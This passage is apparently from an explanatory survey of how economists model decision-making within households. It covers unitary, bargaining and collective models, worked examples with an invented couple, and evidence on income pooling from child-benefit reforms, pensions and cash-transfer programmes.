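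That is hard to do because a couple who stay together never reveal how well off each would have been apart. Nash's rule also depends on how much better one outcome is than another, while most surveys can at best show which outcome a person prefers. Browning and colleagues recommend using bargaining models sparingly, preferably where there is good evidence that couples decide roughly as the model assumes.

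Even economists who favour bargaining models have doubts about the bargaining process. Game theorists can derive Nash's rule from a game in which two people take turns making offers, but Lundberg and Pollak did not think such a game captured the essential features of marriage. They thought the economist Martin Shubik's phrase "complex, loosely structured social interaction" described it better.

The assumption that bargaining leads to an efficient outcome can fail too. In a model by Kaushik Basu, a spouse's influence depends partly on how much that spouse earns, so both work longer than they would like in order to gain a better position. They would be happier if both cut their hours, but whoever did so alone would lose influence. (Later work on limited commitment asks what happens when spouses cannot bind themselves to such agreements.)

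Pollak himself objects that bargaining theory assumes spouses are egoists. Altruism narrows the range of possible bargains, much as Ines and Paul's affection narrowed the range of efficient thermostat settings. As evidence, he cites 19th-century England, where divorce was nearly impossible and married women could not own property until 1870. A bargain between egoists would have left these wives with very little, but Pollak thinks spouses in such weak positions often did better than that. Because he does not measure how much better, the example is more a motivation for his theory than a test of it.

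Chiappori kept the assumption of efficiency but dropped the assumption of a specific bargaining process. His collective model represents each member's influence by a Pareto weight, which is the weight that member's utility receives in the joint decision. The model does not specify whether these weights come from the threat of divorce, custom or affection.

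## 1988 to 2026: the collective model and each member's share

Chiappori set out the collective model in *Rational Household Labor Supply* (1988) and *Collective Labor Supply and Welfare* (1992). In *Household Collective Models* (2018), Donni and Molina give the model's assumption of efficiency the same standing as the basic axioms of consumer theory. Economists can challenge this assumption, but it remains their benchmark.

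In the version that Jayachandran and Voena give, the household chooses its spending to

maximise μ₁u₁(x₁, Q) + … + μₙuₙ(xₙ, Q) subject to p(x₁ + … + xₙ) + qQ ≤ Y

The budget constraint is the same as in the unitary model, but each member's utility appears separately, multiplied by a Pareto weight μᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and can depend on prices, wages, the total budget and distribution factors. Distribution factors change the weights without changing preferences, prices or the total budget. Researchers have used divorce laws, the ratio of women to men in the local marriage market, the wealth of each spouse's relatives and who receives a government transfer as distribution factors. Many of these would also shift threat points in a bargaining model.

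### Ana, Ben and their child

Ana and Ben, another invented couple, have a budget of 100 to spend on Ana, Ben and their child. If Ana controlled all of it, she would spend 40% on herself and 60% on the child. Ben would spend 80% on himself and 20% on the child. Logarithmic utility functions produce exactly these percentages, so if Ana's weight is μ, the couple maximise

μ(0.4 ln a + 0.6 ln c) + (1 − μ)(0.8 ln b + 0.2 ln c)

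where a, b and c are spending on Ana, Ben and the child. With logarithms, the fraction of the budget that goes to each person equals the total coefficient on that person's term. Ana therefore gets 40μ, Ben gets 80(1 − μ) and the child gets 20 + 40μ.

| Ana's weight | Spending on Ana | Spending on Ben | Spending on the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 24 | 48 |

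The allocations in all three rows are efficient. In the middle row, the parents have equal weight, but Ben spends twice as much on himself as Ana spends on herself, because she would rather spend on the child. People's spending on themselves is therefore a poor guide to their influence.

If Ana's weight is always 0.5, the expression the couple maximise simplifies to 0.2 ln a + 0.4 ln b + 0.4 ln c, an ordinary household utility function. The couple then fit the unitary model, and it makes no difference which of them earns the money.

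Now suppose Ana's weight equals her share of the couple's income. If she earns 30 of the 100, the child gets 32, and if she earns 70, the child gets 48. A grant then makes the household richer and also changes the couple's weights, which Jayachandran and Voena call a "balance of power" effect. If Ana and Ben each earn 50 and one of them receives a grant of 10, spending on the child would rise from 40 to 44 with Ana's weight fixed at 0.5, whoever received the grant. When her weight follows income, spending rises to 46 if Ana receives the grant and to 42 if Ben does.

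The direction of this difference depends entirely on the preferences in the example. If Ben were the parent who wanted to spend 60% on the child, paying Ana instead of him would lower spending on the child.

### Income pooling and the 2006 clarification

Browning, Chiappori and Lechene define a unitary household by Slutsky symmetry and its companion condition alone, so they would still call Ana and Ben unitary when the weights depend on income. In the 2006 published version of *Collective and unitary models*, they argued that income pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unitary model.

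To see why income pooling isn't sufficient, suppose Ana does the food shopping and has more say when food is expensive, but neither parent's income affects the weights. Moving income from Ben to Ana changes nothing, so the couple pool their income. But a rise in food prices changes the function they maximise, so their purchases can violate symmetry. This case may be rare, since Browning, Chiappori and Lechene found it hard to imagine a couple whose weights depended only on prices and the total budget.

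More likely, a couple pools its income, but each partner's weight in decisions depends on something else, such as divorce law. A study that paid the mother in some of these families and the father in others could find no difference between the two groups even if each parent's influence varied a lot.

### The sharing rule

If all goods are private, an efficient household's decision can also be described in two stages. The members first divide the money, and then each spends their own part as they like. The sharing rule determines how the money is divided, and it depends on the same things as the Pareto weights. Few couples literally do this with everything they buy, although a personal allowance comes close. The description works because, once each person has spent their part as they like best, nobody can gain unless someone else gives up money.

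Shared goods complicate the first stage, but the couple can settle on the shared spending and then divide what is left. If Ana's weight is 0.3, they spend 32 on the child and divide the remaining 68 into 12 for Ana and 56 for Ben.

The other solution divides the whole budget but gives each person their own price for the shared good, called a Lindahl price. It reflects how much that person values another unit, and the individual prices add up to the market price. Ana now has 30 and Ben has 70. If Ana pays about 56 cents of every euro they spend on the child and Ben pays about 44 cents, each wants their combined spending on the child to be 32. Ana contributes 18 and Ben 14.

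Without the personal prices, the same division of money would give the child 18 instead of 32, as in the models of spouses who don't cooperate. If Ana had 30, Ben had 70 and each decided separately how much to give, Ana would contribute 18 and Ben would contribute nothing.

Researchers usually estimate resource shares, the fraction of the household's resources that each member receives, rather than Pareto weights. A Pareto weight has meaning only relative to the scale used to measure a member's utility. If an economist doubled all of Ana's utility numbers and halved her weight relative to Ben's, the couple would buy the same things.

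### How economists recover the shares

Most spending is recorded only as a household total, so economists have to infer how members divide the money from other behaviour. Chiappori's original method used working hours and treated each person's free time as an exclusive good, meaning that only that person consumes it. In a model without shared goods, Ben's wage can then affect Ana's hours only by changing how much of the household's money she receives.

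Suppose a €1 rise in Ben's hourly wage leads Ana to work two hours less a month, while an extra €100 of unearned household income leads her to work one hour less. The wage rise must have increased the money available to her twice as much as the unearned income did. The same comparison for Ben's hours provides a second equation. Economists can work out how the division of money responds to wages and income from these comparisons and the requirement that all the answers fit one sharing rule.

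Clothing can play the same role because many surveys distinguish men's clothes from women's. Economists call a good assignable if they can observe each person's consumption of it. Suppose that when Ana and Ben's private spending rises by €100, Ana spends €4 more on clothes and Ben spends €3 more. Suppose also that a new divorce law leads Ana to spend €10 more on clothes and Ben to spend €5 less, while their total spending stays the same.

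Any money Ben lost because of the law must have gone to Ana, and only one pair of numbers fits. Ana gets €40 of each additional €100, and the law moved €100 from Ben to her. In both cases, she spends a tenth of her additional money on clothes, and his spending on clothes changes by a twentieth of what he gains or loses.

But these figures don't show how the couple split their money before the law. It may have raised Ana's share from €400 to €500 or from €600 to €700. Browning and colleagues explain that researchers can recover the sharing rule only up to a constant, unless they can assign all the goods or know the individuals' preferences from elsewhere. The constant matters a great deal for deciding whether Ana is poor, though not for deciding whether a reform makes her better off.

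To find the level of each member's share, economists have assumed that people's preferences stay similar when their household changes. One approach uses data on single men and women to infer the preferences of husbands and wives. In 2013, Geoffrey Dunbar, Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur introduced a method that does not need data on singles. According to *Individual Level Inequality*, their method requires an assignable good, such as clothing, for men, women and children. It also assumes that resource shares do not vary with total spending, and that preferences for the good are similar either across people within a household or across household types.

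A later, simpler version uses the change in the fraction of the budget spent on each group's clothes as households become richer. Suppose a given percentage rise in total spending raises this fraction by 0.5 percentage points for men, 0.4 for women and 0.3 for children. Each group's resource share is its increase divided by the total of 1.2, which gives men about 42%, women 33% and children 25%. The calculation uses these increases rather than the amounts spent on clothes, so women do not appear richer just because their clothes cost more.

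The results depend heavily on the similarity assumption and are hard to check with ordinary surveys. Jayachandran and Voena report one check in Bangladesh, where researchers had data on what individuals consumed. The method performed well when it used clothing spending to infer the shares.

Some economists avoid such assumptions and accept a range of possible answers. They rule out any division of the household's purchases that would make a member's choices inconsistent.

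### What household purchases cannot reveal

Influence is easier to study when it changes. If Ana's weight stayed at 0.5, a researcher could observe every purchase the couple made, at any prices, and still not learn what each parent wanted. Another couple would buy the same things if the mother had a weight of 0.4 and wanted to split the money equally between herself and the child, while the father wanted two-thirds for himself and one-third for the child.

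Browning and colleagues find it ironic that this happens in the unitary case, where the household looks most like a single consumer.

If Ben cares about Ana, the household may give her preferences a high weight even if she has no say. For this reason, Jayachandran and Voena distinguish the weight from power, which they say requires agency, the capacity to make choices and shape outcomes. Parents who give their sons more food and education than their daughters give the boys a higher Pareto weight, but this does not by itself give the boys more power.

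In an experiment in China that Jayachandran and Voena describe, researchers measured spouses' influence by asking them to choose between payments at different times, first alone and then jointly. The researchers treated the couple's patience as a weighted average of the spouses' patience. On average, wives had 67% as much weight as their husbands, or weights of about 0.4 and 0.6, and husbands had more influence in 99% of households. This method is more direct than inferring influence from clothes, but it covers only one kind of financial decision.

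### How unequal the shares are

Jeremy Lise and Shannon Seitz estimated in 2011 that ignoring how households divide their resources understates inequality in individual consumption in the United Kingdom by about 50%. They also found that, as people increasingly married partners with similar wages and working hours, inequality between households had risen while inequality within them, which household figures don't show, had fallen.

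Researchers in Belgium asked directly about personal spending. *Individual Level Inequality* divides the results into four groups by the woman's share of the couple's private spending, which averages roughly 35% in the lowest group and 45%, 52% and 61% in the others. This is strong evidence that couples don't all divide private spending equally, but weaker evidence about influence. Even with equal weights, Ana receives 20 of the 60 that she and Ben spend on themselves, a third, which would put her below the average for the lowest Belgian group.

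Private spending is also a small part of most family budgets. In Dutch survey data from 2009, husbands with children spent about €311 a month on themselves and wives about €303, while the family spent around €2,300 on children and other shared goods. These figures suggest near equality on average, but they do not measure how much each spouse valued the shared spending. Private spending was much less equal among Japanese couples, averaging about 78,000 yen a month for husbands and 37,000 for wives.

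Jayachandran and Voena collected estimates of women's relative resource share in low- and middle-income countries, which is women's consumption divided by total adult consumption in households without other relatives. The estimates range from 38% to 55%, and more than two-thirds are below half. Many have wide confidence intervals, so a 45% estimate for one country may not be distinguishable from equality.

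Even moderate differences in members' shares can matter near a poverty line. Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur compared the usual assumption of equal division with their own estimates for Malawi. Under equal division, 91% of people were poor by the World Bank's standard of $2 a day. Under the estimated shares, poverty was about 60% among men, 85% among women and more than 95% among children. In the United States, 11% of childless couples were below a household poverty line, but between 15% and 18% of the people in those couples were poor. The second figure is a range because the more cautious method doesn't settle on a single division.

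Each member's share includes free time as well as money. The Dutch husbands spent about 48 hours a week on paid work and commuting. The wives spent about 29, but did around 15 hours more childcare and other domestic work. An estimate that counts all time outside paid work as leisure would make these wives look much better off than they are.

Many models, like the example of Ana and Ben, include children only through their parents' preferences. Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur instead estimated a resource share for children. They found that in Malawi, a family's first child received about 20% of household resources, and each further child added 5 to 10 percentage points to the children's combined share.

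But a child can have a share of the household's resources without having a say in its decisions. Browning and colleagues cite two studies that allowed for children as decision-makers and found that those over 16 took part in household decisions. This finding counts against models in which only the parents decide, though it gives no reason to treat a seven-year-old as a decision-maker.

### A test on singles and couples

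Because the collective model allows weights to change, it may seem able to explain anything. But it still restricts how a couple's purchases respond to prices. In a two-person household, the compensated response of good i to the price of good j is

sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + (∂gᵢ/∂μ) × vⱼ

The term σᵢⱼ is the response when the weights stay fixed, and it satisfies Slutsky symmetry (σᵢⱼ = σⱼᵢ). In the rest of the formula, vⱼ is the effect of the price change on Ana's weight, and ∂gᵢ/∂μ is the effect of her weight on purchases of good i. Ben's weight is 1 minus Ana's, so only one weight can vary independently, and the departures from symmetry must follow a single pattern across all goods. Researchers need data on at least five goods to test this, because with fewer the restriction always holds.

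Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied the test to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected Slutsky symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling for the couples but did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

The comparison with single people is the best part of the design because symmetry can also fail when economists choose the wrong equations or group goods badly, and these mistakes should affect singles too. A later study of Turkish households benefited from large price changes during high inflation. It found the same pattern except in traditional rural households, where the unitary model still held, whether because members agreed or because one person had authority.

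A second restriction applies even when prices don't vary. Every distribution factor must work through the same weight, so they all shift purchases in the same proportions. Suppose one factor raises Ana's weight by 0.1, which raises spending by 4 on Ana and 4 on the child and lowers it by 8 on Ben. Another factor that raises spending on the child by only 2 must raise spending on Ana by 2 and lower spending on Ben by 4. With only one distribution factor and no price changes, there is no second set of shifts to compare, and Browning and colleagues point out that the collective model can never fail.

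Browning and Chiappori also acknowledge that powerful tests of the model are hard to devise. The Canadian results are good evidence that couples do not behave like one person, but weaker evidence that couples are efficient, since a test can fail to reject a model simply because it has little power. They concluded only that the collective model was a plausible and tractable next step.

### Whether couples are efficient

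The best-known evidence against efficiency comes from farms in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives cultivate separate plots. An efficient household would divide its labour and fertiliser among the plots to maximise total output. *Intensification and intrahousehold decisions* derives the condition that the last unit of each input must add the same amount of output on every plot. If the last bag of fertiliser adds 50 kg of grain on the husband's plot and another bag would add 80 kg on the wife's, moving one bag gains the family 30 kg, which the couple could share so that both were better off.

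Christopher Udry reported in 1996 that households used labour and other inputs less intensively on women's plots than on comparable plots farmed by men. The households could apparently have produced more with the same resources. If so, their decisions were not Pareto efficient, and no set of Pareto weights would explain them.

Rangel and Thomas (2019), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, returned to the question with detailed data on farm households in the same country. When they compared plots within a household, they too rejected efficiency, for every type of household. But they also rejected it when they compared plots farmed by the same person. A woman dividing fertiliser between her own two plots is not bargaining with a spouse, so conflict between spouses cannot explain this second result, though unmeasured differences in soil could.

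Rangel and Thomas concluded that tests based on farming decisions are likely to be misleading. If everyone fails such a test, it can't identify the failures caused by conflict between spouses. Rangel and Thomas's own tests, based on consumption, did not reject efficiency, even in polygynous households, provided the model let more than two people influence decisions. These results substantially weaken Udry's objection, but they don't show that the families farmed efficiently.

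The objection also applies outside farming and in rich countries. In *Efficiency in Household Decision-Making*, Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea studied retirement savings using data on more than a million people in the United States. Many American employers add to what an employee saves. If Ana's employer added 50 cents per dollar and Ben's added nothing, saving $100 in her account instead of his would give the couple another $50. Yet they found that couples commonly failed to put their savings where the employer contributed most. These failures were costly and persistent, and inertia did not explain them.

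A survey suggested that some couples chose the costlier arrangement by mistake and others chose it deliberately, particularly when trust and commitment were weak. The deliberate choices are harder to reconcile with the collective model. Ben may prefer a smaller sum in his own name to a larger one in Ana's if he doubts that she would share it.

The strongest recent support for efficiency comes from an experiment in Nairobi, reported in *Feed the children* (Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2025). In it, 424 married couples chose between money for themselves and nutritious meals for one of their children. Each spouse first chose alone from 11 sets of options, with different budgets and meal prices, and then the couple made the same decisions together.

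In the collective model, the amount a couple jointly spend on meals should lie between what each would spend alone. Ana would spend 60 on the child and Ben 20, and every weight between 0 and 1 gives an amount between the two. When spouses do not cooperate, each relies on the other to pay, and their combined spending is typically lower than either would choose alone. On average, the Nairobi couples' joint spending fell between the two individual choices. Most of their joint decisions also passed a separate test of the collective model that assumed no particular form of utility function.

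The contrast between the models is less clear when only one parent would contribute. Without cooperation, the child would get about 18 if Ana and Ben both contributed, which is less than either parent's preferred amount. But if Ana had 50 of the budget and only she contributed, the child would get 30, which is between the parents' preferred amounts of 20 and 60. An intermediate amount is therefore good evidence against some kinds of non-cooperation but does not rule out every kind, so the separate check is important.

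The experiment also contradicted the common assumption that mothers devote more of a budget to their children than fathers do. When spouses decided alone, husbands on average devoted a larger share of the budget to the child's meals than wives did, so giving these women more weight in the joint decision would have tended to lower spending on meals. However, the couples were sitting together and dividing a sum that researchers had just offered them, so they didn't have to reveal hidden income or trust each other with savings for twenty years.

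*Individual Level Inequality* judges that departures from efficiency are typically modest compared with the evidence for efficiency. Its three authors worked on the Nairobi experiment and developed several of the methods they review. Jayachandran and Voena give more attention to models in which spouses hide income or misstate their costs, often because they have little power and much to gain. The collective model seems most reliable for everyday spending that both spouses can see, and least reliable when one spouse must give up control now in return for a promise.

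### When weights change during a marriage

Whether spouses' Pareto weights change also depends on how far they can rely on each other's promises. If Ana and Ben could make a fully binding agreement when they married, which economists call full commitment, a later law or grant would not change their weights. It could change the weights only for couples who had not yet married.

In models of limited commitment, the spouses keep their agreement only while neither would do better by abandoning it, so a better alternative changes the agreement only if a spouse would otherwise take it. If Ana's weight starts at 0.3 and a new law makes leaving the marriage as good for her as staying with a weight of 0.4, Ben has to accept an increase to 0.4 to keep the agreement.

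The increase lasts even if parliament later repeals the law, unless Ben's alternatives improve enough for him to demand a change. According to Jayachandran and Voena, a policy can therefore have a lasting effect on some marriages and none on others. A small monthly payment to Ana might not increase her influence if her alternatives were still much worse than her marriage, while a larger one would change how the couple spent all their money.

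## 1990 to 2016: natural experiments on who receives the money

A survey could find that families spend more on their children when the mother earns a larger part of the income, even if her control over money has no effect. Households that each act as one decision-maker could produce this pattern. For example, half of all couples might be keen on education. They spend 40% of their budget on the child, and the mother, who trained for a career, earns half the income. The other couples spend 30%, and the mother earns a fifth. Spending on children then rises with mothers' earnings, although moving money from one parent to the other would not change how either kind of family spends.

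Earnings cause other problems too. Even a unitary household may buy more childcare when the mother's wage rises. If she works longer hours, the family may start paying for things she used to do herself. Spending plans can also affect earnings, as when a couple who want expensive lessons for their child decide that the mother should take a job.

Researchers therefore looked for income that did not come from current work. Later they turned to natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in the law, that move money between spouses for reasons unrelated to what the couple want.

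### Unearned income in Brazil

In *Intra-Household Resource Allocation*, Thomas (1990) used a Brazilian survey from 1974 and 1975 in which each household member reported their own income. He tested income pooling by comparing the effects of mothers' and fathers' unearned income, which included pensions, social security, rent and gifts. He left out rural families because the survey recorded all farm income as belonging to the head of the household. This left more than 25,000 urban households.

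Thomas looked at six outcomes: the household's calorie intake, its protein intake, the number of children a woman had borne, the number who had survived, and the height and weight of children under eight. For every outcome except height, he rejected the hypothesis that mothers' and fathers' income had equal effects. Mothers' income had about seven times the effect of fathers' income on calorie and protein intake, and almost 20 times the effect on child survival.

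The last ratio became well known, but the effects behind it are small. Thomas estimated that another 10,000 cruzeiros a year for the mother, about a third of an average household's income, was associated with a child survival rate 0.4 percentage points higher. The same sum for the father was associated with a rate 0.02 points higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ratio is large and unstable because its denominator is so close to zero.

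Unearned income also doesn't fully solve the inference problem. More than half of women's unearned income came from pensions, which may reflect years of past work, and women who had worked may have differed from other women in other ways. Thomas controlled for both parents' education but otherwise had to assume that unearned income was unrelated to a family's tastes, which he called a strong assumption. When he counted only income from assets, mothers' income still had a larger effect than fathers' on calories and protein, but neither parent's income had a detectable effect on child survival. This test was weak because only about 5% of women reported such income.

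Thomas also considered whether bad data could explain his results. If the survey recorded fathers' unearned income less accurately than mothers', fathers' income would appear to matter less even if households pooled all their income. But this error would shrink fathers' apparent effect by the same proportion for every outcome, so the ratio of mothers' effect to fathers' would also be the same for every outcome. Thomas's estimates of this ratio ranged from about 4 to 18, but were too imprecise for him to rule out that the ratios were all equal. His results could therefore still be consistent with income pooling if the survey had measured fathers' income badly enough.

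One of his findings is harder to explain by recording errors. Mothers' income had about five times as large an effect on their daughters' weight for height as on their sons', while fathers' income had a larger effect on their sons'. Errors in recording a mother's pension should distort the apparent effect of her income on sons and daughters alike.

### The British child benefit reform

A British reform in the late 1970s came closer to an experiment. Until then, the state had supported children in two ways, described in *Child Benefit* (Greener and Cracknell, 1998). The Family Allowance was a weekly payment for second and later children. The government had meant to pay it to fathers when it began in 1945, but the MP Eleanor Rathbone persuaded Parliament to pay mothers instead. Parents could also claim child tax allowances, which reduced their income tax and typically raised the father's take-home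 pay.

From April 1977, Child Benefit replaced both with a tax-free weekly payment for every child, including the first, usually made to the mother. The government phased out the tax allowances over the next two years. In a typical family with one child, the father's take-home pay fell and the mother, who had received no allowance before, began receiving a weekly payment. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, puts the amount that moved between the spouses at about 6% of average household spending.

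*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) used the government's Family Expenditure Survey to compare what families bought before and after the change. It focused on clothing, which the survey recorded separately for men, women and children, and found strong evidence that spending shifted towards women's and children's clothes relative to men's.

The shift appears to have been large. A later study of the same reform by Jennifer Ward-Batts implies, according to Fisher, that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's clothing fell by about 43%. Clothing and footwear made up about 12% of spending by families in the original study. Given that share and the average clothing ratios for couples with two children, a family that spent £100 a week would have spent roughly £1 more on the mother's clothes and £1.20 less on the father's after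 £6 had moved from him to her. Changes of this size are believable, even though the percentages look dramatic.

The study's weakness is that every family with children faced the reform at the same time, so anything else that changed in those years, such as fashion, the relative price of clothes or the number of women with jobs, could have affected the comparison.

### Couples without children

Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, checked this using couples without children, who received neither the old tax allowance nor the new benefit. She first reproduced the original result for families with children, then found that childless couples had also increased their spending on women's clothes relative to men's.

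Childless couples can show what would have happened without the reform. Suppose the ratio of women's to men's clothing spending rose by 0.30 among parents and by 0.25 among childless couples. If the same outside trend affected both groups, the reform would explain only the difference of 0.05. In Hotchkiss's data, the difference between the two groups' changes was statistically insignificant, according to Fisher's 2014 working paper, which has the same title as his article. Hotchkiss tried several explanations for the pattern and concluded that the evidence could rule out neither bargaining nor income pooling.

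Her objection does not fully refute the original finding. The study also found a shift towards spending on children's clothes, and childless couples buy too few of these to be a good guide to trends in that spending.

Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, used records for individual households and covered a much wider range of goods. After the reform, families spent larger shares of their budgets on toys, children's pocket money and meals out, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff, which mostly men used. She did not find similar shifts among married couples without children, and she rejected the hypothesis of income pooling.

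Hotchkiss and Ward-Batts disagree about whether childless couples also changed their spending. Ward-Batts has the better evidence. A fashion trend could explain a change in the ratio of women's to men's clothing, but it is unlikely to lead parents to buy more toys and less pipe tobacco. Still, her conclusion about the reform depends on comparing parents with childless couples, and the two groups may respond differently to inflation or rising female employment.

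### The same country in 2003

Fisher studied another British reform, this one to tax credits, which top up the income of low-paid families. Before April 2003, a couple's tax credits usually came with the wages of the partner who worked enough hours to qualify, most often the father. The reform split off the part meant for children and paid it to the main carer. By October 2003, women received 87% of the child payments made to couples. For a family with two children, the average claim was about 8% of household spending.

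This time some parents could serve as a comparison group. Fisher compared low-income couples, whom the reform affected most, with middle-income couples, using a sample of 3,757 households. He estimated a rise of about 15% for women's clothes and about 5% for men's, but neither change was significant. His standard errors give a range for men's clothes from a fall of 25% to a rise of 46%, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% fall of the 1970s. The estimate for women's clothes is too imprecise to rule out the earlier 22% rise.

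Fisher suggests that clothes had become so much cheaper that couples no longer argued about them. In his sample, clothing made up about 5% of spending, less than half the earlier figure. Women were also more likely to have jobs than in the 1970s, and their hourly pay was closer to men's.

Low-income couples did change their spending on other goods. Relative to the comparison group, they spent about 34% less on gambling and more on toys and musical instruments. The largest effect, on home improvements, is difficult to believe. Fisher reports a rise of 108.6%, but applying the formula he uses for gambling to his home-improvement coefficient of 2.47 gives spending almost 12 times as high, so the published percentage seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Few families pay for building work in a given fortnight, so a few large bills can change the average substantially.

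Fisher tested 14 kinds of spending, so one or two effects would probably have looked significant at the 10% level by chance. He acknowledges the problem and argues that theory predicted the direction of most of the effects. His results are evidence against complete income pooling, but much weaker evidence that mothers' money goes to children. For example, families in the most affected group cut their spending on holidays, which children presumably enjoy.

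### Grandmothers' pensions in South Africa

Someone other than a parent may control additional money in a family. In the early 1990s, South Africa greatly expanded its old-age pension for Black citizens. By 1993 the pension was worth about twice the median income per person in rural areas, and more than a quarter of Black children under five lived with a recipient. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65.

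Esther Duflo used this expansion in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (2003). Three-generation families tended to be poorer, so comparing children who lived with a pensioner with those who did not would have been misleading. Duflo instead compared children who lived with someone just old enough for a pension with children who lived with someone slightly too young. She measured weight for height, which responds quickly to better food or less illness, and height for age, which reflects nutrition over a longer period.

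Duflo found that pensions paid to women considerably improved girls' weight for height but had little effect on boys'. She found no similar effect of pensions paid to men, a difference that contradicts income pooling.

The comparison assumes that the pension changes how a household spends its money but not who belongs to it. Eric Edmonds, Kristin Mammen and Douglas Miller cast doubt on this in 2005. They found that when an older person reached pension age, women in their thirties tended to leave the household, while young children and younger women tended to join it. Suppose a grandmother's pension lets her daughter move away for work and leave a well-fed girl behind. The average weight of girls in pensioners' households would rise, even if spending on the children already there had not changed.

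Duncan Thomas, who had done the Brazilian study, made a related point with Amar Hamoudi in 2014. They found that pensioners were more likely to live with adults who were shorter and less educated. A pension cannot change an adult's height, so it must have changed who lived together. If these adults' children were also less healthy, their arrival would hide some of the pension's benefit. The bias could therefore run in either direction, and the objection weakens Duflo's evidence but does not show that the pension had no effect.

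### Cash for mothers in Mexico

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families if their children attended school and the family went for health checks. The money went to mothers from the start, partly because of earlier economic research, as Jayachandran and Voena explain.

The programme became famous for its randomised evaluation, in which the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive the programme first while the rest waited. But the evaluators randomised only whether a village received the programme. In every village that did, the money went to mothers, because the designers had already decided whom to pay and wanted to find out whether the programme worked. So no group of fathers received the same grant on the same terms.

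A difference between the two sets of villages can therefore have several causes. The families had more money, the mother controlled it, the conditions gave parents new reasons to send children to school, and mothers attended talks about health and nutrition. If mothers then bought more vegetables, any of these could be responsible.

Researchers tried to separate the causes indirectly. Families usually spend a smaller fraction of their budget on food as they become richer, so a grant that only made families richer should have lowered that fraction. It stayed about the same, and Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene concluded that mothers had gained influence and preferred to spend more on food. However, the talks about nutrition could have had the same effect, and a mother may also feel that money from a programme for children ought to go on food.

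In their 2014 paper, they added a second distribution factor, the size and wealth of the wife's family network compared with the husband's. They did not reject the collective model's restriction that both factors shift purchases in the same proportions. Testing this restriction is more demanding than showing that the grant changed spending.

Gustavo Bobonis (2009) compared the grant with income changes caused by rainfall, which affects the whole household's harvest. The grant raised spending on children's goods, while extra income from good rain did not. This suggests that the recipient matters, but families may treat a regular grant differently from extra income from one wet season, regardless of who receives it.

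The evidence on transfers was mixed. In a footnote, Fisher contrasts the studies from Mexico and South Africa with work on Brazil by Luis Braido, Pedro Olinto and Helena Perrone (2012), who found evidence of income pooling.

### Tea, orchards and factory jobs

After 1978, economic reforms in China made cash crops, including tea and orchard fruit, more profitable to grow. Women had an advantage in picking tea's delicate leaves from low bushes, while men had an advantage in orchard work, where height and strength help. The reforms therefore raised women's earnings in tea-growing counties and men's earnings in places with orchards.

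Nancy Qian used this difference in *Missing Women and the Price of Tea in China* (2008). Many Chinese families preferred sons, and in some places noticeably fewer girls survived than expected. Qian compared children born before and after the reforms, in counties that did and did not grow tea. Higher income for women improved girls' chances of survival, and higher income for men worsened them. An increase in women's income equal to 10% of average household income raised the proportion of girls among surviving children by about one percentage point. Higher income for women also increased schooling for both boys and girls, while higher income for men reduced it for girls and did not change boys' schooling.

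Part of this could happen in a household with one set of preferences. If parents in a tea county expected their daughters to earn more as adults, they might value girls more even if the mother's influence had not changed. But that would not explain why boys there also stayed in school longer.

Qian's study is a less direct test of income pooling than the British reform, because it concerns earnings and the reform concerned money that no one had to work for. But it may be more useful for deciding whether women's economic position affects their children, since most families live mainly on what they earn.

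Most of these studies infer spouses' influence from what families buy or how their children fare. Kaveh Majlesi (2016) instead used a Mexican survey that asked couples who made various household decisions. He found that when demand for labour shifted towards women, wives gained more say. Bargaining models predict this even for women who do not take a job. This measure is also imperfect, because a couple may say they decide together when one of them nearly always gives way.

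### Shifting the burden of proof

Politicians paid benefits to mothers on common-sense grounds long before economists could show that it made a difference. According to Greener and Cracknell, the minister Barbara Castle argued when introducing the Child Benefit Bill in 1975 that the money should go to the person who cared for the children and managed the budget for their food and clothing.

In 1995, Harold Alderman, Pierre-André Chiappori and three co-authors asked in the title of a paper whether it was "time to shift the burden of proof". Until then, researchers who doubted the unitary model had been expected to show that it was wrong. Alderman and colleagues thought the evidence against income pooling had become strong enough for economists to use the collective model by default and expect anyone using the unitary model to justify it.

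Their argument also rested on the consequences of being wrong. If a government wrongly assumes that a household is unitary, it may pay the wrong person and do little for the children it wanted to help. If it wrongly assumes the collective model and pays the mother in a household that pools its income, the money does as much good as it would have done in the father's hands. The second mistake seems to do little harm, which is a reason to act on the collective model even if the evidence is incomplete.

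This reasoning is sound when two ways of paying a grant cost the same. It is less convincing when targeting has drawbacks, for instance if paying through wages is cheaper or the payment causes conflict at home. The rule also doesn't establish which model is true. Alderman and colleagues wrote before most of the natural experiments described here, and Chiappori had an obvious interest in the model he had devised.

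The research nevertheless reached policymakers. The British government first planned to pay its Working Families Tax Credit to the main earner in each couple. According to the Women's Budget Group's *from the purse to the wallet*, campaigners cited research showing that mothers were more likely to spend money on children, and the government agreed to let couples choose who received it. In 2003 the government went further and paid the new child credit to the main carer, the reform that Fisher studied.

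### What the results leave open

The studies make it hard to believe that households in general pool their income. The British reform of the 1970s is the clearest case because it moved money between spouses without conditions. Thomas's results and those from South Africa, Mexico and China support the same conclusion. The likely errors differ from one study to the next, so badly recorded pensions in Brazil, for example, cannot explain the findings on pipe tobacco in Britain.

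Concluding that mothers spend more on children than fathers do goes a step further. Jayachandran and Voena judge that few studies strongly support this conclusion, although they think the evidence as a whole suggests it.

The results are even weaker evidence of how couples reach decisions. Thomas warned that rejecting equal income effects does not mean accepting any particular alternative. A mother who bought more children's clothes after the 1977 reform may have had a higher Pareto weight or a better threat point in an uncooperative marriage, or she may have been spending her own money without bargaining.

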